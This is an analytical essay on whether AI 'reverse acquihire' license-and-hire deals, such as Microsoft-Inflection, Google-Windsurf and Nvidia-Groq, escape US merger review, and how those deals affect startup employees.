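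None of these three inquiries has led to a public result. American agencies often drop investigations without announcing it, so the inquiries may or may not still be open. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that either agency had sued over a license-and-hire deal or sought a penalty for failing to report one.

### Does the HSR Act cover these deals?

The companies' position is that they had nothing to report under the HSR Act, which applies to acquisitions of shares, assets or control of a business. The American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* explains that hiring people involves none of these. Licensing the startups' technology doesn't change this, because the agencies have generally treated only exclusive licenses as acquisitions of assets, and the startups kept the right to license their technology to others.

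Fridman makes the fullest case against that position. She argues that the buyer acquires the startup's know-how and business information, and that these are assets even though they are intangible. Her best evidence comes from divestiture orders, in which the government lets a merger proceed if the companies sell off part of the business. Those orders regularly list know-how among the assets to be sold, and one from 2019 defined business information to include the "unwritten knowledge of employees". Fridman reasons that if one company can sell such knowledge, another can acquire it. She also cites a 1960 federal court ruling that called "acquire" and "assets" imprecise terms covering a broad range of transactions.

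The argument has some weak points, several of which Fridman concedes. No divestiture order has treated the employees themselves as assets. Many of the orders are settlements, in which companies agree to broad wording to get a merger through, and a court need not read a statute as broadly. A company that sells know-how under a divestiture order is also supposed to give up that line of business, whereas Inflection was free to keep using everything it had licensed to Microsoft.

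Fridman thinks merger review might be inappropriate if a large company simply lured away a startup's staff and paid the startup nothing, so the dispute depends heavily on what the payment to the startup was for. She argues that $620 million is far too much for a non-exclusive license, and compares it with AI licensing deals worth at most $50 million a year. The comparison is poor, as she admits, because those deals were for data, not models. Microsoft's own explanation to the CMA supports her argument better. The company said it took the license so that the former Inflection employees could use their know-how without the risk of a lawsuit, which comes close to saying that it paid for the know-how.

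The government could also use an FTC rule against avoidance. If companies structure a deal to escape the HSR Act, the agencies can ignore the structure and look at the substance. The Fridman comment describes how they did this to Canon and Toshiba. Toshiba sold all the voting shares in a subsidiary to a specially created company for $900, and sold Canon a single non-voting share for $6 billion. Canon could then wait for clearance before taking formal control. The two companies settled in 2019 for $5 million, a weak deterrent for a purchase of that size.

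The Canon case is of limited help to the agencies because Canon really was buying the subsidiary, despite the paperwork. Microsoft never owned Inflection, so the agencies would still have to persuade a court that taking its team and know-how amounted to acquiring assets. The rule does make motive relevant, however. If Thompson is right that companies chose these deals to get around hostile regulators, proof of that would strengthen the government's case that they should have filed. Microsoft's claim that it never wanted to own Inflection would be a defense.

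Even if the FTC won that argument, it would have to define which hires require a merger filing without covering ordinary recruitment. Fridman suggests looking at the amount paid, the share of staff who moved, and whether the buyer took over what the startup used to do. The Inflection deal meets all three criteria, but the others are harder to classify. Nearly two-thirds of Adept's employees went to Amazon, but only about 30 people moved from Character.AI to Google, and Character.AI kept running its chatbots. In August 2024 Amazon hired the founders and about a quarter of the staff of the robotics startup Covariant, and paid $380 million. A rule narrow enough to exempt ordinary recruitment might miss some of these deals, and companies would soon learn to keep their hiring just under the limit.

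### Does Section 7 apply?

Section 7 also covers only acquisitions of shares or assets, so much of the same argument applies. But the government can use Section 7 even against an unreported deal that closed years ago, if it can show that the deal is likely to harm competition.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *Acquihires and Antitrust* argues that such a case would usually fail. These deals mainly transfer talent, and employees can leave again, so the center considers their effect on market structure too fleeting for Section 7. It finds the possible harms too speculative for the Sherman Act's ban on agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It also warns that treating the deals as suspect would discourage useful exits and make it harder for people to change jobs. *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?*, in the newsletter Competition on the Merits, likewise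 argues that a reverse acquihire looks more like an employment contract than an acquisition.

The point about fleeting effects is weaker than it sounds, because Suleyman's Microsoft stock vests over ten years and Fridman cites research that found people are more likely to stay when a buyer takes their whole team. The center's companion piece, *Acquihires and Other Antitrust Ghost Stories*, itself separates deals mainly for staff from license-and-hire agreements, in which the buyer also gets technology. Arguments about the freedom to change jobs apply better to the staff deals than to a $620 million license.

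Jing thinks both camps overlook a more basic problem. Antitrust law normally treats an employer as a customer buying labor, and so treats hiring as harmless. This can obscure cases in which a company hires a competitor's whole team and the competitor disappears. Fridman points to economic research suggesting that acquihires can also harm employees by reducing the number of companies competing for scarce specialists, which holds down pay. The CMA examined only chatbots and AI models, so its decision did not test that theory.

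The center's strongest argument is about proof. If Fridman is right that the deals all targeted successful companies, the government should have good cases to choose from, but Inflection was not one of them. She calls it a rising star, while the CMA found that its chatbot had a tiny, stagnant market share and that competitors hardly noticed it. An American court would probably have seen much the same evidence.

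Character.AI looks like a better case. In the CMA's figures for early 2024, it had 5 to 10 percent of British chatbot visits, more than Copilot and behind only ChatGPT and Google's Gemini (10 to 20 percent). Google was therefore hiring the founders of the next-largest chatbot after its own. But Character.AI kept its product and most of its staff, people used it mainly for entertainment, and website visits are a crude measure of competition. The government would have to prove that the company became a weaker competitor because its founders left.

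Even if the government won, a court could not order engineers to go back to their old employer the way it can order a company to sell a factory or a subsidiary. It could perhaps cancel the license, but that would do little to revive a startup that had already lost its team. The practical advantage of a reverse acquihire in the United States is that, although the ban on harmful acquisitions may well still apply, enforcement comes too late to save much. Only a review before the deal closes would avoid that problem, so the dispute over the HSR Act matters more than the one over Section 7.

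### Enforcers' statements in 2026

Officials remained suspicious of these deals after Khan left. Early in 2026 Ferguson told a Bloomberg podcast that the FTC would examine how companies structure acquihires, looking for features that would bring them under merger law. ML Strategies, a Washington consulting firm, quotes him as saying that technology companies had recently made such deals without reporting them under the HSR Act, and that the FTC might consider whether to "promulgate additional guidance". Omar Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, called acquihires a "red flag", according to the International Center for Law & Economics. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, both Democrats, urged the two agencies to investigate, arguing that the deals escape scrutiny and "risk further consolidating the Big Tech industry".

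State attorneys general can bring their own Section 7 cases, and their national association, NAAG, has published an article describing reverse acquihires as an emerging question for antitrust law. So the deals have critics in both parties and at several levels of government, but none has yet argued the legal theory before a judge.

Ferguson's guidance would be the easiest first step. The FTC did something similar in 2013, when it wrote a rule requiring drug companies to report certain transfers of patent rights even when the seller kept some rights to manufacture. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2015, but it deferred to the FTC's reading of the statute, as judges then had to when a law was ambiguous. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so to defend a new rule for AI startups, the FTC would have to persuade judges that know-how is an asset.

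## Windsurf and Groq: Thompson's full argument and the evidence, 2025 to 2026

Khan left the FTC in January 2025, and the deals got bigger. In June, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Google made a license-and-hire deal with the coding startup Windsurf in July, and Nvidia made one with the chip designer Groq in December.

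### The sale of Windsurf

Varun Mohan and Douglas Chen, classmates at MIT, founded Windsurf in 2021. It sold an AI tool that helps programmers write code. By July 2025 it had about 250 employees and annualized sales of $82 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf* (2025).

OpenAI had agreed in May to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. There is no sign that merger review stopped the purchase. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* reports that it unraveled partly because Microsoft, through its agreement with OpenAI, would have gained access to Windsurf's technology. Microsoft owns a competing product, GitHub Copilot, and according to one of the reports Tsai (2025) collected in *Google “Acquires” Windsurf*, Mohan objected to Microsoft having that access. OpenAI's exclusivity period then ran out, as its spokesperson confirmed to Garfinkle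 (2025) in *OpenAI’s $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses*.

On July 11, Google announced it had hired Mohan, Chen and some of their research staff. Reuters' *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal* (2025) describes the $2.4 billion as fees for a non-exclusive license and says Google took no stake in the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses out as Google hires Windsurf's CEO and top talent* cites The Information's report that the sum also covers several years of pay for the people Google hired. Any part that is pay goes only to those who moved, while the license fee goes to the startup and can reach all its shareholders.

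Most of the staff stayed behind under Jeff Wang, the head of business. Over the weekend some of them approached two other AI startups about buying Windsurf, and both chief executives declined to talk. On Monday, July 14, Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin, announced it was buying what remained of Windsurf, including the product, the brand and the staff. It did not disclose the price.

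### Thompson's argument

Thompson's article for subscribers that week was called "Google and Windsurf, Stinky Deals, Chesterton's Fence and the Silicon Valley Ecosystem". Its one-line summary in Stratechery's *Mergers and Acquisitions* calls the Google deal the latest "stinky deal" and "downstream" of regulators' reckless treatment of startups. A former Google engineer who writes the blog In Retrospect reproduced a longer passage containing most of the argument.

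Thompson's argument begins with regulators making it slow and risky to buy startups. Large companies, "starting with Microsoft", found that the easiest way around this was to separate the acquisition from the hiring. Buyers gradually realized that when they are only hiring, "they don’t have to hire everyone". Thompson thought this broke an "implicit social contract" that had made startup jobs much less risky for ordinary employees, who could expect a buyer to take the whole team if the startup failed.

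The remaining steps follow from that, though his public words support them less directly. If a startup job is riskier, startups must pay more to recruit or settle for weaker candidates, and a job at Google looks better by comparison. The companies that merger enforcement was meant to restrain therefore gain an advantage over the startups that might challenge them. Semafor's *Employment woes are coming for startup talent* (2025) quotes Thompson as writing that this is "very bad for startups" in the long run.

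Chesterton's fence comes from the English writer G.K. Chesterton, who said that a reformer who sees no use for a fence should not be allowed to remove it until he can explain why someone put it there. In Thompson's argument, presumably the fence is the ordinary acquihire and the purpose regulators overlooked is protecting employees.

One weakness in the comparison is that no regulator told Google to leave most of Windsurf's staff behind. Taking everyone was only a custom, which Google and the founders chose to ignore, and it may not be a very old one. In Retrospect describes Google's purchase of the chat company Meebo, around 2012, as one of the first in which Google assessed and took a whole team instead of picking individuals. This is one engineer's memory of one buyer, but it suggests that large companies were choosing among startup employees long before Khan ran the FTC.

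### Where $1 billion goes

An invented example shows what employees can lose. Suppose a large company is willing to spend $1 billion on a startup. Investors own 50 percent of the startup, and the founders own 20 percent. The 20 employees the buyer wants to hire own 10 percent, and the other 80 employees own 20 percent. The employees have vested (earned, by staying long enough) half of their shares.

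In a purchase, the buyer pays $1 billion for all the shares. In the license-and-hire deal, the buyer pays the startup a $600 million fee and sets aside $400 million in pay for the people it hires, including $250 million for the founders. The startup keeps $90 million of the fee to continue operating and pays the other $510 million to holders of vested shares.

| Invented example | Purchase | License-and-hire deal |
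|---|---|---|
| Investors | $500 million | $300 million |
| Founders | $200 million | $370 million |
| 20 hired employees | $100 million | $180 million |
| 80 remaining employees | $200 million | $60 million |
| Cash left in the startup | None | $90 million |

The remaining employees get an average of $750,000 each instead of $2.5 million. Even in the purchase, they would normally have to stay with the buyer for some time to collect the unvested half. In the license-and-hire deal, they keep their shares in a startup that has lost its founders.

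The founders do much better in the second deal, which gives them a reason to prefer it even if no regulator is watching. Danco (2025), in *A startup is a bundle, and Windsurf broke the bundle*, admits that this was his "reflexive cynical read" of Windsurf at first. The example also leaves out liquidation preferences, the rule that investors get their money back before anyone else when a startup is sold. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025), in *13 July 2025*, thinks the deals get around those preferences, startup governance generally, and competition regulators.

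The size of the gap depends on how the buyer divides its money and on whether the startup pays for unvested shares. If the whole $1 billion went into the license fee and the startup paid all of it out on every share, everyone would get the same as in a purchase. So the structure allows the buyer or the startup to shortchange the remaining staff, but doesn't force them to.

### What Windsurf's staff got

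Peter Walker, who runs data research at Carta, a company that manages startups' share records, explained the risk to employees in *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal* (2025), the day after Google's announcement. Shareholders would receive the fee as a dividend, but many employees probably held options, which become shares only after they vest and the employee exercises them. Walker pointed out that an acquisition speeds up vesting under most option agreements, but this deal was explicitly not an acquisition. Carta later reported in *Windsurf Vested Employees Will Be Paid Out After All* that employees with vested shares would apparently get their money. But most of the staff had been there for less than a year, the usual minimum before anything vests, and their position was still unclear.

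Google's deal left more than $100 million in Windsurf. The investor Balaji Srinivasan, in a post that Tsai collected, thought the founders meant this money for the employees, but that the legal caution around any big technology company's deals kept Mohan from saying so. If he was right, fear of regulators added to the staff's distress that weekend, although they would have done better than the first angry reports suggested.

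Cognition then solved much of the problem. It gave every Windsurf employee a share of the proceeds, waived the one-year minimum and accelerated vesting, according to VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition*. Three weeks later it offered buyouts worth nine months' salary to the roughly 200 people it had just taken on, according to Mascarenhas and Huang's *Cognition Offers Buyouts to Newly Acquired Windsurf Staff*. The venture firm Kleiner Perkins reportedly tripled its money on Google's deal alone.

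This fits Thompson's account fairly well. An ordinary purchase gave the staff the protection that the license-and-hire deal had not, and they got it only because a second buyer turned up. It is less clear whether such episodes make recruiting harder for startups. Spenser Skates, who runs the software company Amplitude, told Garfinkle (2025), in *The Windsurf and Scale deals underscore a fragile reality for startup employees*, that candidates should now ask founders outright whether they are going to leave. Another founder, Henry Shi, doubted that employees had the leverage to get better terms. These predictions by people in the business don't show that fewer engineers joined startups afterwards, and the effect would be hard to find in pay data from a time when Meta was offering individual researchers tens of millions of dollars a year.

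### Nvidia and Groq

Groq designs chips for inference, the work an AI model does after training. Nvidia dominates the AI chip market. On December 24, 2025, the two companies announced that Nvidia would license Groq's technology, again non-exclusively, and hire its founder, Jonathan Ross, its president and other staff. The deal was worth about $20 billion, nearly three times Groq's valuation that fall. Groq's finance chief stayed to run the remaining company.

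Nvidia's accounts make this look very much like a purchase. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports from the annual filing that Nvidia paid $13 billion at closing and owed another $4 billion within a year. The other $3 billion or so is probably Nvidia stock for Groq's staff, which would count as future pay. Nvidia recorded $2.5 billion of the price as technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill, which is the amount a buyer pays for a business beyond the value of the assets it can identify. Goodwill includes the value of a team that already works together. Under American accounting rules, a company can record new goodwill only when it acquires a business. In a later quarterly filing, Nvidia calls the unpaid part "accrued purchase consideration". Antitrust law has its own definitions, so this doesn't prove that Nvidia had to report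 the deal, but a license was plainly a small part of what it bought.

Thompson wrote about the Nvidia-Groq deal on January 6, 2026, in "Nvidia and Groq, A Stinkily Brilliant Deal". The article's public summary (Thompson, *Groq*) calls the deal the "most potent application" so far of the "don’t-call-it-an-acquisition" model. The fullest account of the article comes from a third party, Ray Data Co. According to its *stratechery nvidia groq deal* (2026), Thompson argued that earlier deals had avoided unwarranted scrutiny, but that scrutiny would have been warranted for this one, which also avoided it, because Groq's chips were truly different and very good at tasks that need a fast response. By March, he was calling it "the Groq acquisition" in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*.

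Groq does not fit Thompson's claim about employees. About 90 percent of them were moving to Nvidia, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). They got cash for their vested shares and Nvidia stock for their unvested shares, at the $20 billion valuation. Those who stayed also got cash for vested shares, plus a stake in the continuing company. Even employees who had been there less than a year got something. According to Ray Data Co's summary, Thompson acknowledged that the staff did well.

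He could reply that they did well because Nvidia chose to be generous, and that employees cannot rely on a buyer's generosity. The anger over Windsurf may also have had an effect. The investor Yohei Nakajima had hoped in July that it would lead to common standards for treating staff in such deals.

But Groq is good evidence for the first part of Thompson's argument, about why buyers avoid acquisitions. Nvidia hired nine-tenths of Groq's staff and paid nearly all its shareholders, so it did not choose this structure to leave people out. Nvidia had abandoned its purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022 after Khan's FTC sued, and it could expect a long fight over buying any competitor.

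Nvidia could also expect awkward questions about customers. In a letter to the company, Warren and Blumenthal (2026) cite a Reuters report that OpenAI had been considering Groq's chips as an alternative to Nvidia's for some tasks, and that the deal ended those talks. OpenAI then agreed to take a large amount of inference capacity from Nvidia. If Thompson is right about where the structure came from, large companies learned it because regulators were hostile to fairly harmless acquisitions, and it later allowed a much more worrying one to avoid review. That is a serious charge against Khan's FTC and a good argument for closing the gap in merger review.

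### Why the deals outlasted Khan

Windsurf's founders went to Google six months after Khan left the FTC. In September 2025 Nvidia spent more than $900 million to hire the chief executive of Enfabrica, a chip startup, and license the company's technology.

One explanation is that the pressure continued after Khan left. Thibodeau (2025), who worked on acquisitions at Google and Slack, still thought that summer that pressure from the FTC and the Justice Department often made partial deals the only option. Google had particular reason to be careful, because federal judges had recently ruled that it held illegal monopolies in search and advertising technology.

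Dotan and Newcomer (2025), in *Windsurf's Double Deal Marks a New Frontier for M&A*, accept that the 2024 deals were "markers of the Lina Khan era", but think the structure caught on because of its other advantages, mainly speed. Mark Zuckerberg's hiring spree at Meta had made every other large company anxious to assemble teams at once, and Wang was leading Meta's new group within weeks of the Scale announcement. A Silicon Valley lawyer also told Dotan and Newcomer that a buyer gets the know-how without the startup's older, incompatible technology.

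Speed as a reason for these deals is partly related to merger review, but Thompson accuses regulators of recklessness, and the normal 30-day wait is hardly reckless. The freedom to choose which people and technology to take is more clearly a separate reason, since it would appeal to buyers even if review took only a few hours.

Part of Thompson's best reply is in the passage already quoted, where he describes companies that first wanted to avoid regulators and only later noticed that they could choose which employees to hire. If he is right, the deals should continue after Khan, because buyers now know about that advantage. He could add that speed and choice of staff were just as useful in 2015, yet large technology companies did not start paying hundreds of millions of dollars for deals like these until 2024, after several years of hostile enforcement.

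The price of AI researchers was rising in the same years, so the dates of the deals alone cannot show whether merger enforcement or that rising price explains them. Few buyers before then had thought a few dozen people were worth billions of dollars, so they had less reason to go to such trouble to hire them without buying the company. In Retrospect, written by an engineer, predicts that the deals will fade when more people learn to train leading models.

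A more useful test is who still buys whole companies. If fear of merger review matters, the giants should prefer license-and-hire deals, while buyers with less to fear should make ordinary acquisitions. The prominent deals mostly follow that pattern. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia made the best-known license-and-hire deals. OpenAI tried to buy all of Windsurf, even as a ProMarket article urged the agencies to block the purchase, and it bought io, former Apple designer Jony Ive's hardware startup. Cognition bought the rest of Windsurf. Stratechery also covered Atlassian's purchase of The Browser Company, which makes web browsers, and SpaceX's acquisition of Cursor, an AI coding tool that competed with Windsurf.

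There are exceptions. Meta bought a small voice startup, PlayAI, outright in the same month as the Windsurf deal. Google agreed in March 2025 to buy the cloud security company Wiz for $32 billion, although a purchase of that size was certain to get a thorough review. Google wanted Wiz's product and customers, whereas at Windsurf it seems mainly to have wanted a team. So even a giant with every reason to fear regulators will go through a review if it wants the whole business. These are also only the famous cases. And because the giants are the companies best able to spend billions on a few people, some of the same pattern would appear even if they had no fear of review.

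### Critics who want stricter enforcement

Siegel Singh (2026) shares Thompson's worry about employees but draws the opposite conclusion about regulators. In *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don’t Exit*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, she also says the deals threaten an unspoken social contract. She adds that early employees often use the money from an exit to start their own companies, as PayPal's did in the 2000s, so a deal that leaves them out may lead to fewer startups later. But she blames incumbents protecting their position, and wants antitrust enforcers to examine those companies' conduct more closely.

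Her example of Scale AI shows a kind of damage missing from Thompson's public argument. After Meta bought its stake, Google and OpenAI stopped using Scale because they worried that their confidential information would reach a competitor. Google had been Scale's largest customer. Scale laid off about 200 people the following month.

Making acquisitions easier or reviewing license-and-hire deals more strictly would reduce the advantage of those deals, but the two policies would treat Groq very differently. If acquisitions were easier, Nvidia might have bought Groq outright, a deal that even Thompson apparently thinks deserved close review. Easier acquisitions would not necessarily help employees, either. If Google wanted only some of Windsurf's staff, it might well have left the others behind even under a very permissive FTC.

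Startups could protect their staff more directly by changing the option agreements that Walker described, so that vesting also speeds up when the founders leave in a licensing deal. Jake Cooper, founder of the software company Railway, went further and asked founders and investors to declare publicly that a buyer must take "all or none" of their people. Thibodeau wrote his article as a rebuttal, arguing that many of these deals are hard choices made in distressed companies, and that a startup that has promised "all or none" may find that the only buyer wants just some of its staff.
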